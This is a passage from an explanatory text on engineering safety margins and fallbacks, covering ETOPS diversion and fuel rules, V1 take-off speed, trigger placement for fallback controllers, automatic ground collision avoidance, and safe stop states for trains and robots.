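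The whole route must stay within the approved flying time of an alternate, calculated at the one-engine speed in still air, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, AeroSafety World (2007). On the example crossing, the midpoint is 1,000 nm, or 150 minutes, from each alternate. The airline therefore needs a 180-minute approval, because a 120-minute approval is too short even when extended to 138 minutes.

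### The equal-time point

If an engine fails early in an ocean crossing, the crew would reach land sooner by turning back than by going on. This holds until the equal-time point, where both take equally long, and after that going on is quicker. A failure at the equal-time point is usually the worst case, so planners use that point to calculate how much fuel and time a diversion could need.

Let *D* be the distance between the alternates, *R* the speed over the ground when returning, and *C* the speed over the ground when continuing. If the point is *x* miles from the airport behind, the two times are equal when

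*x* / *R* = (*D* − *x*) / *C*

Solving for *x* gives

*x* = *D* · *R* / (*R* + *C*)

Now add a 50-knot headwind to the example. The aircraft makes 350 knots over the ground if it continues and 450 if it turns back, so

*x* = 2,000 × 450 / (450 + 350) = 1,125 nm

Returning takes 1,125 / 450 = 2.5 hours, or 150 minutes, and continuing takes 875 / 350 = 2.5 hours. The point is 125 nm beyond the middle of the ocean because the wind makes the aircraft faster on the way back.

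A steady wind along the track moves the equal-time point but does not change the diversion time from it. The wind adds to one groundspeed what it takes from the other, so their sum, *R* + *C*, is always twice the airspeed, and the diversion time, *D* / (*R* + *C*), stays the same. With a 100-knot headwind, the equal-time point would be at 1,250 nm, but the crew would still be 150 minutes from land.

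Real winds can vary along the route and lengthen a diversion. Suppose the aircraft has a 50-knot tailwind for the first half of the crossing and a 50-knot headwind for the second. At the midpoint, the crew would face a headwind in either direction, and either airport would be about 171 minutes (1,000 / 350 hours) away. A crosswind also lengthens the diversion because the aircraft has to point partly into the wind to stay on track.

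EASA tells airlines to calculate the equal-time point using the wind and temperature at the height where the aircraft would cruise on one engine. An aircraft that has lost cabin pressure flies lower and more slowly, often in a different wind, so its equal-time point may be somewhere else.

### Equipment that runs out

A diversion is limited by fuel and by systems that work for only a certain time. If a fire starts in the cargo hold, for example, the suppression system releases a gas that keeps it under control for a limited period. For diversions of up to 180 minutes, Section 121.633 of the US regulations (eCFR) requires the flight to the alternate to take at least 15 minutes less than the most limited system can last.

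The flight in the example needs 150 minutes, so every time-limited system must last at least 165 minutes. The FAA says the extra 15 minutes allow for circling near the airport, or for breaking off one approach and making another.

The calculation uses still air and the one-engine speed. Ignoring the wind can make the estimated flying time too short, but using the one-engine speed often makes it too long, because a cargo fire doesn't normally stop an engine. If the aircraft could fly at 480 knots on both engines, it would reach an alternate from the midpoint in 125 minutes in still air, and a 165-minute system would have 40 minutes to spare.

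The two simplifications do not always cancel out. With the opposing winds described above, the same aircraft would take about 140 minutes on both engines, which leaves a comfortable margin. If it also lost an engine, it would take 171 minutes, and the suppression system would run out about six minutes before landing. The regulation would still allow the flight, because the still-air time is 150 minutes. The FAA's guidance states that an actual diversion may take longer than the authorised time, provided the aircraft was within its approved area and the airline met the system limits.

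Beyond 180 minutes, planners have to include the wind and temperature and make two separate checks:

- For cargo fire suppression, they calculate the diversion at the normal cruise speed with all engines running.
- For the most limited of the other systems, they use the one-engine speed.

Imagine a longer crossing, with alternates 2,800 nm apart. In still air the midpoint is 210 minutes away on one engine and 175 on two. The fire suppression must last at least 190 minutes, where the simpler calculation would have asked for 225. If 50-knot winds opposed the aircraft in both directions, the fire diversion would take about 195 minutes and the suppression would have to last 210. (For the other systems, the US regulation does not clearly subtract the 15 minutes. The FAA's guidance and EASA both do.)

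The FAA suggests that airlines first plan each long route in still air and then again with expected winds, perhaps for each season. Before each flight, they have to check that every diversion would stay within the systems' limits in the forecast winds.

### Fuel for the worst of three diversions

An aircraft that loses an engine in cruise usually has to descend, because the remaining engine can't hold it at its normal altitude. An aircraft that loses cabin pressure has to descend much further, to where people can breathe or the oxygen on board will last. Jet engines burn more fuel per mile in the thicker air lower down.

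Section 121.646 of the US regulations requires planners to compare three diversions from the most critical point on the route: one after the cabin loses pressure, one after an engine fails, and one after both happen at once. The aircraft must carry enough fuel for whichever diversion needs the most. EASA uses the same three cases, known together as the critical fuel scenario, and sets the altitude after a loss of pressure at 10,000 feet, or higher if there is enough oxygen.

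The table compares them for the 2,000 nm crossing. The fuel flows and low-altitude speed are illustrative values for an imaginary mid-sized twin-engine aircraft. Each time is measured from that case's equal-time point.

| Failure | Airspeed | Time to an alternate | Fuel flow per hour | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure only | 400 knots | 150 minutes | 4,800 kg | 12,000 kg |
| Loss of cabin pressure only | 340 knots | 176 minutes | 5,400 kg | 15,900 kg |
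| Both together | 340 knots | 176 minutes | 5,700 kg | 16,800 kg |

Planning only for engine failure would leave this aircraft almost five tonnes short of fuel in the worst case. Most of that shortfall comes from the loss of cabin pressure, which makes the aircraft fly slower and burn more fuel. Which of the two low-altitude cases needs more fuel could be different for another aircraft, so planners have to calculate both.

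The combined case also departs from the single-failure assumption. It is still plausible, because fragments from a bursting engine can puncture the cabin.

The regulation then prescribes additions. Here they are for the combined case, again with illustrative quantities:

| Reason | What the aircraft must carry | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the wind forecast | Enough for a wind 5 percent less favourable than forecast | 150 kg |
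| Icing | The greater of two amounts: fuel burned because of ice on the airframe, including anti-icing, for 10 percent of the time when icing is forecast; or fuel for anti-icing throughout that time | 250 kg |
| Wear that increases fuel consumption | 5 percent more fuel, unless the airline monitors the deterioration | 850 kg |
| Waiting to land | Enough to circle for 15 minutes at 1,500 feet above the airport | 1,100 kg |
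| Landing | Enough for an instrument approach and landing | 500 kg |

The total is about 19,650 kg. Some aircraft also need fuel for the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity, if the flight depends on it during the diversion.

The wind addition is small because the airline uses a forecast from a model that the regulator accepts. Without such a forecast, it would have to add 5 percent of the diversion fuel, here about 840 kg. So by using better information, the airline can carry almost 700 kg less fuel. Similarly, an airline that measures its aircraft's fuel consumption does not have to assume the standard 5 percent allowance for wear.

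Planners compare these 19,650 kg with the fuel the normal plan would leave in the tanks at the critical point. If it would leave 21,000 kg, they add nothing. If it would leave 18,000 kg, they have to add more than the missing 1,650 kg, because the aircraft burns some of the extra fuel carrying it there.

Section 121.646 requires a simpler calculation for passenger and cargo jets with more than two engines once they fly more than 90 minutes from an adequate airport at normal cruise speed. They must carry enough fuel to reach an adequate airport after a sudden loss of cabin pressure, circle for 15 minutes and land. Before 2007, US rules required these aircraft to carry enough oxygen for this emergency but did not explicitly require enough fuel to reach an airport afterwards.

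### Climbing and clearing the ground on one engine

The crew also need margins closer to the ground. US certification rules, in part 25 of the same code, require a twin-engine aircraft that loses an engine on take-off to be able to climb at a gradient of at least 2.4 percent once its wheels are up, or 24 feet for every 1,000 feet it travels forward. With one engine stopped, the minimum is 2.7 percent for an aircraft with three engines and 3 percent for one with four.

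Planners may not use all of this performance when they check for obstacles. For a twin-engine aircraft, they first subtract 0.8 percentage points from the measured, or gross, gradient to get the net gradient, which here is 1.6 percent. The path calculated from the net gradient must clear every obstacle by at least 35 feet vertically, unless the aircraft will pass far enough to one side.

Most of the margin comes from subtracting 0.8 percentage points from the aircraft's climb gradient, rather than from the 35-foot clearance. Suppose there is a hill three nautical miles, or about 18,200 feet, after the point where the climb begins. Over that distance, an aircraft climbing at 2.4 percent gains about 146 feet more than one climbing at 1.6 percent. If the net path clears the hill by exactly 35 feet, the real aircraft should clear it by about 180 feet. The margin grows with distance, which makes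 sense because a small error in the gradient also causes a larger error in height the further the aircraft flies.

For the cruise, planners also subtract 1.1 percentage points from the climb gradient of a twin-engine aircraft with one engine stopped, which gives its net path. After an engine failure at high altitude, the aircraft descends slowly until the remaining engine can hold it level, a manoeuvre called driftdown. If planners rely on driftdown to cross high ground, the net path must clear terrain near the track by 2,000 feet. Terrain clearance hardly matters over the open ocean, but part of the Greenland ice sheet is higher than 10,000 feet, so an aircraft that loses cabin pressure above it may need enough oxygen to stay higher for a while.

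All these margins assume that the rest of the aircraft is intact, which was not true of American Airlines 191.

### How often engines may stop

A margin for flying on one engine is useful only if the remaining engine keeps running. Regulators therefore limit how often engines of a given type may shut down in flight. They count nearly every cause, including a shutdown that the crew chose as a precaution. (EASA makes an exception if the engine relights immediately and automatically.)

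The FAA's target for an aircraft-engine combination used up to 180 minutes from an airport is at most 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, or one every 50,000 hours. A combination with a rate of about 0.05 could qualify for 120 minutes if the manufacturer showed that planned corrections would lower it to 0.02. For diversions longer than 180 minutes, EASA gives 0.01 as an example of a low enough rate, even for the longest flights anyone expects.

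EASA's guidance includes the formula behind that figure. It gives the probability per flight hour that both engines fail for unrelated reasons:

*p* = 2 × *c*(*T* − *t*) × *mt* / *T*

*T* is the length of the flight and *t* the length of the diversion, both in hours. *c* is the hourly chance that an engine stops in normal cruise, and *m* is the hourly chance that the remaining engine stops while working harder during the diversion. The 2 appears because either engine may fail first. Based on past data, EASA takes *c* as half the overall shutdown rate and *m* as twice the overall rate.

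If the example crossing is part of an eight-hour flight and the overall rate is 0.02 per 1,000 hours, *p* is about 1.4 in a billion. EASA's limit for approvals up to 180 minutes is 3 in a billion, so the flight is within it. At 0.05 per 1,000 hours, *p* would be about 8.6 in a billion, nearly three times the limit. Because the formula multiplies two engine failure rates, a rate 2.5 times as high makes a double failure more than six times as likely.

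EASA acknowledges that most accidents involving engines have had causes that the formula does not cover, such as an engine bursting, a single cause making more than one engine fail, or a crew mishandling the failure of one engine. Other rules address some of these. For example, the FAA's 2007 rule limits "dual maintenance", meaning work on both engines, or on another duplicated system, during the same maintenance visit, because a mechanic who fits a seal wrongly on one engine might do the same to the other.

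If the worldwide fleet exceeds its target shutdown rate, the FAA asks the manufacturers how they will reduce it. If the FAA finds the problem unsafe, it can order corrections, and it can withdraw the ETOPS approval. EASA warns against reacting to the rate alone, because a high rate early in an engine's life may reflect a single shutdown. It may also demand changes after one serious event, even when the average rate is still good. An aircraft approved before it has any service record can lose its approval immediately after such an event.

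Section 121.374 of the US regulations sets thresholds for individual airlines. An airline must review its operations for common causes and systematic errors if its in-flight engine shutdown rate over twelve months exceeds 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours for diversions up to 120 minutes, 0.03 for diversions up to 180 minutes (or 207 minutes in the North Pacific), or 0.02 for longer diversions. It then has 30 days to report its findings and any corrections.

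Exceeding these thresholds triggers an investigation and does not automatically ground the aircraft. This is sensible because the counts are small. Ten twins that each fly 4,000 hours a year accumulate 80,000 engine-hours. Two shutdowns would give a rate of 0.025 per 1,000 engine-hours, which is acceptable for 180-minute flights, but a third would raise it to almost 0.038, which is over the limit. The extra shutdown could easily be bad luck, but it could also be the first sign of poor maintenance, and only an investigation can tell which.

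### Why fixed margins work here

The margins can be simple because the failures they cover have limited effects. When an engine stops, the aircraft loses that engine's thrust and any electrical, hydraulic and air supplies it provided. Designers know what will be lost and must provide enough from other sources. The ETOPS certification rules (as published by CustomsMobile) require at least three independent sources of electrical power. EASA adds that any one of them must be able to run the essential equipment if the other two fail.

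Engineers have also measured how aircraft perform after an engine fails. An airline's manuals must give fuel flows on one engine at different speeds and power settings, the altitudes the aircraft can hold, and its performance during driftdown and holding. Manufacturers who want approval for a new engine without waiting for service experience have to run it through 3,000 simulated flights with its rotors deliberately out of balance. The test includes three full-length diversions at the highest power the engine may sustain, the last of which comes within 100 flights of the end to show how a worn engine performs. Engineers also fly the aircraft on one engine for the maximum diversion time.

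When planners add 15 minutes or 5 percent, they are therefore adding it to a tested figure. The margin has to cover only the remaining errors, such as a slightly wrong forecast or a delay near the airport.

One objection is that fixed margins ignore the risk of a particular flight. The same 15 minutes apply to a new aircraft in calm weather and to an older one heading into a storm. That margin is a quarter of a 60-minute diversion but only a twelfth of a 180-minute one, even though wind can delay an aircraft more on a longer diversion. In the example with opposing winds, the planners could meet the rule for fire suppression while knowing from the forecast that an aircraft with a fire and a stopped engine would arrive too late. If planners calculated each flight's risk, they might put more fuel on the flights that need it and less on the rest.

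The usual defence of fixed margins is that people can check them before every departure. A dispatcher, who plans the flight on the ground, can check that 150 minutes is less than 165, and so can the captain. Under US rules for scheduled airlines, both must sign the release, and they may sign only if they believe the flight is safe. An inspector can repeat the calculation months later. An estimate of each flight's risk would depend on a model with many uncertain inputs, and an airline in a hurry would have an incentive to choose favourable values for them.

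The reply is convincing for most of these rules, partly because they are less rigid than the objection suggests. The fuel calculation already uses the day's winds and forecast icing, and only the additions are fixed. The reply is weaker for the still-air limit on fire suppression, because a dispatcher could easily check the forecast wind. Regulators already require this check beyond 180 minutes, and requiring it below that threshold too would do little harm.

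A drone operator could likewise set a fixed margin, such as 15 minutes of battery in reserve. Anyone could check the battery before take-off, but without an equivalent of the one-engine tables for a failed obstacle detector, the check would not show that 15 minutes was enough.

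## Setting the trigger and the last safe moment to switch

Reserve fuel or battery charge helps only if the fallback starts while enough remains to complete it. To set a trigger, engineers find the last moment at which the fallback would succeed, then subtract the time the monitor and the crew take to act. Airline crews use such a trigger, the speed V1, on every take-off.

### How engineers calculate V1

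A crew whose engine fails during take-off can either brake to a stop on the runway or continue and climb away on the remaining engines. The crew switches from the first fallback to the second at a speed called V1. A faster aircraft needs more room to stop and has less runway left, so braking works only up to a certain speed. Continuing works only above a certain speed, because a slower aircraft still has a long way to accelerate with reduced thrust.

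The official definition of V1, which the Flight Safety Foundation quotes, has two parts. V1 is the highest speed at which the pilot can take the first action to stop, such as braking, and still stop within the calculated distance. It is also the lowest speed at which the pilot can continue the takeoff after an engine failure and reach the required height within the distance allowed. The flight-training site Boldmethod gives that height as 35 feet.

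The manufacturer first selects VEF, the speed at which the critical engine is assumed to fail. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 25.107 Takeoff speeds* requires V1 to be at least VEF plus the speed the aircraft gains while the pilot recognises the failure and reacts. The Code's *§ 25.109 Accelerate-stop distance* (2012) defines the stopping distance for an engine failure as the distance needed to accelerate to VEF, continue to the highest speed reached, and brake to a halt. AOPA's *Mentor Matters*, a column for private pilots, adds that the manufacturer must use the same VEF to demonstrate both stopping and continuing the takeoff.

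Imagine a twin-engine aircraft that gains 3.9 knots per second on both engines and 1.6 on one, and loses 5.8 knots per second when braking. The engine fails one second before V1. If the crew continues, the aircraft must reach 150 knots, and then needs another 400 metres to leave the ground and climb to 35 feet. Leaving out the further allowances in the real rules, the distances from the start of the take-off are:

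| V1 | Distance to stop | Distance to continue |
|---|---|---|
| 120 knots | 1,630 m | 2,730 m |
| 130 knots | 1,900 m | 2,480 m |
| 140 knots | 2,200 m | 2,220 m |
| 150 knots | 2,530 m | 1,930 m |

With V1 at 140 knots, the two distances are almost equal, and the aircraft needs about 2,220 metres of runway. On a 2,500-metre runway, any V1 from 130 to 149 knots would work. On a 2,000-metre runway, the aircraft could stop only with a V1 of 133 knots or less, and could continue only with a V1 of about 148 knots or more. An engine failure between those speeds would leave the crew with no workable fallback, so the airline must lighten the aircraft before departure.

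### One second to react

Pilots often call V1 the take-off decision speed, and so do some accident investigators. AOPA considers this "subtly, but critically, incorrect", because the pilot must already be acting on the decision at V1. Suppose a tyre bursts on the imaginary aircraft at 140 knots, with both engines running, and the pilot takes three seconds to start braking. By the time braking starts, the aircraft is doing 152 knots, and it runs off the end of a 2,220-metre runway at about 85 knots.

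*Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?* (van Es, 2010), a study from the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, reports that certification assumes one second between the engine failure and V1. Flight manuals then allow some extra time after V1. *Rejected Takeoff Authority* (2019), from the business aviation magazine BCA, also gives pilots as little as one second.

One second is short compared with the reaction times that van Es collected. In a 1970 Qantas simulator study, pilots did not know that an engine would fail just before V1. In 14 percent of cases, at least two seconds passed before anyone called out the failure. The pilot then took at least two more seconds to act in 35 percent of cases, and more than four in 17 percent. In five real accidents, the time from recognising the problem to acting on it ranged from 0.8 to 4 seconds, and was over two seconds in four of them.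 In a later simulator study at Cranfield, pilots reacted faster as speed increased, but more slowly again close to V1, where a delay does the most harm.

A single assumed reaction time also leaves out the slowest responses. Sherry (2025) proposes that designers repeat a procedure under varied conditions and count how often the operator fails to finish in time. He considers a procedure acceptable only if this happens fewer than once in 1,000 runs. By that standard, a trigger that leaves only enough time for the average pilot is set much too late.

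### The trigger inside the recoverable set

An aircraft doing 150 knots halfway along a runway is still inside the safe set, but it may no longer have room to stop, which would put it outside the recoverable set of the stopping fallback.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026), a paper on learned controllers in mobile phone networks, adds a third set, the trigger set. It must lie within the recoverable set, which lies within the safe set. The monitor lets the nominal controller run while the system is in the trigger set, and the fallback starts when the system leaves it.

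A system with only one number to control shows how far apart the three boundaries can be. Let *x* be a drone's tilt in degrees, with a safety limit of 10. From one time step to the next, the tilt changes as follows:

*x*′ = 1.2*x* + *u*

Left alone, the tilt grows by a fifth at each step. The correction or push from whichever controller is in charge is *u*, and the fallback can reduce the tilt by at most 1 degree per step. It makes progress only if the tilt after the step is smaller than before:

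1.2*x* − 1 < *x*, which gives *x* < 5

From 4 degrees, the fallback brings the tilt to 3.8, then 3.56, and reaches level flight on the ninth step. From 6 degrees, the tilt grows to 6.2, then 6.44, and passes 10 on the ninth step, even though the fallback is correcting as hard as it can. At exactly 5 degrees, the fallback holds the tilt steady but cannot reduce it. Between 5 and 10 degrees, the fallback can no longer save the drone, but a monitor that checks only the safety limit would report nothing wrong for several more steps.

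Now suppose that the nominal controller stays in charge for one more step after the monitor detects a problem, and that it can push the tilt outward by 0.5 degrees in that step. The tilt must still be below 5 when the fallback takes over:

1.2*x* + 0.5 < 5, which gives *x* < 3.75

If the switch takes one step longer, the tilt must be below 3.75 degrees after the first of the two steps, so the trigger must be below about 2.7 degrees. Each further step of delay lowers this limit, to 1.8, 1.1, 0.5 and then 0.01 degrees. With seven steps of delay, no trigger works, because the nominal controller could tip even a level drone past 5 degrees before the fallback began.

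Measurement errors lower the trigger too. If the sensor may read half a degree too low, the trigger for one step of delay has to drop from 3.75 to 3.25.

Engineers can also enlarge the recoverable set by making the fallback stronger. If the fallback could correct 1.5 degrees per step, it would recover from anything below 7.5 degrees. At 2 degrees per step, it could hold the drone at the limit, and the safe and recoverable sets would be the same. Al-Eryani gives the general form of this condition and warns that engineers often treat the two sets as the same without checking that the condition holds. He also requires the fallback to have more control authority than the nominal controller, since otherwise it could not undo that controller's actions.

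### False alarms and missed alarms

An early trigger protects against slow reactions and bad measurements, but it also starts the fallback on flights that would have gone well. If gusts regularly tilt the drone to 3 degrees, a trigger at 2.7 degrees will interrupt many ordinary flights. Moving the trigger to 3.5 degrees would prevent most of these false alarms, but the fallback would then sometimes start too late.

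Decision theory gives a simple rule for choosing between the two errors. Let *p* be the probability, given what the monitor can observe, that the system will be lost unless the fallback starts. If a missed alarm costs *M* and a false alarm costs *F*, starting the fallback is the better choice when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 999 times as harmful as a false alarm, the fallback should start as soon as the probability of danger exceeds 1 in 1,000. This rule would be right even though nearly all activations would be false alarms.

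Take-off procedures follow this logic by allowing fewer reasons to stop as speed rises, because stopping for a false alarm becomes more dangerous. Van Es reports that many airlines tell crews to stop for any failure or warning up to a fixed speed, typically 80 or 100 knots, while stopping is easy. From there to V1, crews stop only for an engine failure or for something that affects the safe handling of the aircraft. Above V1, they stop only if the aircraft is unsafe to fly. Most modern aircraft also suppress minor warnings from about 80 knots until they have climbed to 1,500 feet, so that a small fault does not lead to a dangerous stop.

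The formula assumes that people keep using the system however often it interrupts them. A system that could prevent 98 percent of crashes would prevent only 49 percent if half the pilots switched it off. One that could prevent 90 percent would do much better if every pilot left it on.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The designers of Auto GCAS, the F-16's automatic recovery system, had this problem in mind when they ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". Shapiro explains the first two in *Point of Recovery*, an article for the US Air Force. The system must not put the aircraft out of control or exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, and it must let pilots fly low, fight and keep close formation without interruption.

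The computer predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now and compares it with a stored terrain map. It starts the recovery when the predicted path is about to enter a buffer above the ground. It therefore calculates the edge of the recoverable set directly, using the manoeuvre it would fly. The FAA VAIL project's *GCAS Details*, which describes the method for civil aircraft, adds that the system withholds the manoeuvre if it detects that the aircraft is landing.

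The harder an aircraft can pull out of a dive, the later the recovery can be triggered. In a 30-degree dive at 400 knots, an aircraft with its wings level loses about 140 metres of height while pulling out at five times the force of gravity. At only twice the force of gravity it would lose about 540 metres, so it would have to start about four seconds earlier, when the pilot might still have been planning to pull up unaided. Harder recoveries let military jets get closer to the ground before the system acts, which minimises needless activations, according to *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a report for the FAA on fitting such systems to light aircraft.

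Testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Shapiro. The Air Force began using the system on its F-16s in late 2014. Shapiro describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity. His jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet and was less than four seconds from a fatal crash when the system rolled it upright and made it climb.

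The highest published count is from the developer, Lockheed Martin, whose undated page *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and an earlier article from the laboratory gave 10 and 11, with the latest save in July 2020. The counts probably differ because the pages were last updated at different times. The Air Force had expected the system to save ten lives over the F-16's remaining service, and all three counts exceed that.

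These counts are good evidence that the system works when a pilot is unconscious, because it is hard to see what else could have saved the student. They do not show how often it fails or activates needlessly. AFRL says the system can prevent 98 percent of deaths from flying a controllable F-16 into the ground, but a list of saves cannot confirm that figure without a matching list of crashes. The Air Force had made a similar mistake earlier. Shapiro reports that it halted the programme after the system became functional in the early 1990s. When Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the decision in 2003, he found that the accident study behind it did not compare accidents with flying hours. After adding the hours, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots who reacted too late or were incapacitated.

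A version for light aircraft is much more prone to false alarms. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, tested NASA's software on a simulated Cessna 172. It prevented a crash from 98.45 percent of more than 60,000 random starting conditions. They then ran it on position records from more than 8,000 real Cessna flights around Los Angeles, totalling about 3,000 hours. The software would have taken over needlessly at least once on 34 percent of the flights, mostly near airports.

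The recovery was therefore good, but few pilots would tolerate the trigger. LeClair and colleagues give a baseline of 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours in US general aviation, or about 0.03 in 3,000 hours. Hook and colleagues estimate that a system of this kind could prevent at most about a quarter of these accidents. On those figures, it would needlessly interrupt more than 300,000 flights for every fatal accident it prevented. This ratio is very rough, because many of the flights were training circuits, the records lacked wind data, and errors in recorded height caused some of the alarms. But even if the ratio improved tenfold, nearly every pilot would experience only needless interruptions from the system.

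One way to reduce false alarms is to block activations close to runways. Hook and colleagues checked this on 2,318 flights from March 2021 and found that blocking raised the share of flights with no activations from 40 to 66 percent. It also removes the protection near runways, so the designers are accepting some missed alarms.

LeClair and colleagues distinguish a nuisance activation, which comes too early but does no harm, from an erroneous one, which could cause a collision. They propose a limit of one nuisance activation per 1,000 hours in cruise over mountains. For erroneous activations, the limits are one per 10,000 hours near airports and one per 100,000 hours en route. The system is allowed to fail to do its job once per 1,000 hours, 10 to 100 times as often as it is allowed to create a new danger. These limits follow the F-16 order of priorities, which makes sense for a backup that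 intervenes in flights that are nearly always safe.

### Whether pilots obey a fixed trigger

Auto GCAS starts its manoeuvre automatically, but pilots have to carry out the V1 rule themselves, and most get little practice in real aircraft. Van Es estimates that crews reject about one take-off in 1,800, and that nearly nine in ten of those rejections happen below 100 knots. A long-haul pilot may reject a take-off only once in 25 years.

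Van Es examined 135 accidents and serious incidents between 1980 and 2008 in which a commercial crew began to stop after V1. In 90 percent of them the aircraft did not stop on the runway. The rate of these events per take-off was about a quarter lower after 1993, when a Boeing-led group published a training package to discourage such stops, than before. He notes that more reliable engines and better tyres may explain the improvement as well as the training does.

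His figures on whether the crews were right to stop changed less than they seem to have done:

| | 1980–1993 | 1994–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Should have continued | 51% | 44% |
| Right to stop | 33% | 32% |
| Unknown | 16% | 24% |

The share of wrong decisions appears to fall, from 32 out of 63 in the earlier period to 32 out of 72 in the later one, but the share of unknown cases rises by about as much. Without the unknown cases, about 60 percent of decisions were wrong before the training package and 58 percent after it, so there is little sign that pilots' judgement improved.

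The study cannot show how often pilots obey the V1 rule, because it covers only accidents and serious incidents. It leaves out crews who had a failure after V1 and correctly continued, which makes pilots look less obedient than they are. It also leaves out late stops that ended uneventfully, and so misses some cases where pilots may have broken the rule.

Many of the late stops began with a problem the rule handles badly. In the later period, 82 percent of late stops had causes unrelated to the engines, such as tyre failures or wrongly set flaps. After an engine failure, a pilot can check the engine instruments and compare the speed with V1, but no instrument shows whether a violent vibration makes an aircraft unsafe to fly. On one take-off from Frankfurt, a burst tyre shook the aircraft so badly that the captain, who had never felt anything like it, concluded that it could not fly. He managed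 to stop on the runway.

In another case at Frankfurt, in 1993, a Boeing 747 captain saw two buzzards over the runway, heard a bang and believed birds had damaged two engines. He rejected the take-off at 177 knots, above V1, and steered onto soft ground to avoid the landing-guidance equipment beyond the runway. Only one engine had taken in a bird. V1 is calculated on the assumption of a single failure, so if two engines had failed, continuing might have been the worse choice.

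More recent evidence comes from individual cases. At London Gatwick on 28 June 2024, a first officer responded to the automatic "V1" call by pulling the thrust levers back, when he should have moved his hand to the control column. Masson quotes an account of the incident in *Any rejected takeoff from above V1 is a potential overrun*, a post on EASA's website. The aircraft had a brake fire but stopped with about 700 metres to spare, and the first officer could not explain why he had pulled the levers back. He had not disagreed with the rule or misjudged a failure, so a stricter policy would hardly have helped.

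Airlines have a similar rule for landing. An approach counts as unstable if the aircraft is not at the right speed, on the right path and properly configured by a fixed height, often 1,000 feet in cloud. The crew must then go around, which means climbing away and trying again. The Flight Safety Foundation estimated in its 2017 report on go-around decisions that crews do so after only about 3 percent of unstable approaches. The figure is approximate because it covers the whole industry and airlines define unstable approaches differently. Even so, crews ignore the rule so often that it hardly works as a trigger.

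Part of the reason may be that the height is set well inside the recoverable set. A crew that is slightly too fast at 1,000 feet can still correct the approach or go around later, and most such landings end without damage. Each of these landings makes the rule look more like a false alarm. After V1, by contrast, a pilot who waits to see what happens quickly runs out of runway. Lowering the height might improve compliance, but it would also leave less time for a crew that needs to go around.

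There is a good case for leaving pilots some discretion. Van Es judged that 23 of the 72 crews who stopped after V1 in the later period were right to do so, and the rule makes an exception for an aircraft that is unsafe to fly. OPSGROUP's *Go No Go Why Are We Rejecting Above V1*, an article from an association of flight crews and dispatchers, cites an MD-83 in 2017 as a case where stopping was right. A jammed elevator had kept the aircraft's nose from rising, so it could not have taken off. Flight 191's crew, by contrast, followed a fixed procedure that did not fit their failure.

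The objection to discretion is that pilots must use it within a few seconds, with poor information, at a speed where wrongly deciding to stop usually takes the aircraft off the runway. Even investigators with months to study a case do not always decide whether the pilot was right. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that after a Boeing 737 first officer stopped above V1 because he thought the aircraft was unsafe, the Dutch Safety Board neither faulted nor condoned his decision.

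The exception is easier to defend when it depends on something the pilot can check. If the nose does not rise when the pilot pulls back, the pilot knows that the aircraft cannot take off. A loud bang or a strong vibration is much weaker evidence of that. Van Es recommends training crews for failures other than engine failures and turning as many of these judgements as possible into "if–then" rules that crews learn beforehand.

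## Choosing a state to end in

When a crew rejects a take-off in time, the brakes can stop the aircraft on the runway even if an engine has failed. The aircraft can stay there while engineers inspect it, unless the brakes catch fire, as they did at Gatwick in 2024. Controllers have to keep other aircraft off the runway in the meantime. Afterwards, the aircraft can taxi away or be towed.

Every safe end state must meet the same four conditions. The system must be able to reach the state with whatever still works, and must be able to stay in it. It must not endanger other people while it is there, and it must have a way to leave.

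### Trains, aircraft and robots with legs

Trains pass the first test more easily than most other systems. Air pressure in a pipe along the train holds the brakes off, so if the pipe bursts or the train breaks in two, the pressure falls and the brakes come on. The signals then keep other trains away.

Even so, stopping is sometimes wrong for a train. When a lorry caught fire on a shuttle train in the Channel Tunnel in November 1996, the operating rules required the driver to carry on and deal with the fire in the open air. Then a warning light indicated that the train might derail, and the driver followed the rule for that warning and stopped inside the tunnel. Everyone on board survived, but they had to escape through thick smoke. Each rule made sense for the failure it covered, but the two required opposite end states.

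An aircraft can't stop until it has landed, so it has to be what engineers call fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working after a failure. A twin-engine airliner therefore needs a lot of fuel and spare equipment for a diversion. A small drone falls between systems that can stop safely anywhere and those that must keep working, because it can switch off its motors and drop, which is acceptable over an empty field.

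Unlike a stopped train, a two-legged robot needs power to stay upright, because its motors must keep correcting its balance. If someone cuts the power, the robot falls. When a rigid post 1.7 metres tall topples, its top hits the ground at about 7 metres per second (25 km/h). A robot's knees would fold and slow the fall somewhat, but it could still badly hurt a person standing next to it.

The usual rules for emergency stops suit machines that do not fall over when they lose power. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. In category 0, the machine loses power immediately. In category 1, it comes to a controlled halt and then loses power, and in category 2 it halts but keeps power. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows only categories 0 and 1, so an emergency stop always ends with the power off.

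That is right for most robot arms, which have brakes to hold their joints. A category 0 stop makes a humanoid fall. A category 1 stop can work if the robot sits or kneels during the controlled part. Boston Dynamics' programming interface for Spot, its four-legged robot, offers both kinds of stop. One command cuts motor power at once, and another lets the robot settle on the ground first.

Sitting down takes time, though, and the motors stay powered throughout. If the robot is crushing someone's hand, the person needs the power off immediately. Sitting down also depends on the balance controller, which may be the part that has failed. A category 2 stop would keep the robot standing only while the controller, sensors and battery kept working.

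In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a new edition of ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots. ISO 25785-1, its standard for robots that need active control to stay upright, was still a draft that year. A factory can avoid much of the danger from a falling robot by keeping people out of its reach, but this is not possible in a home.

### The minimal risk condition

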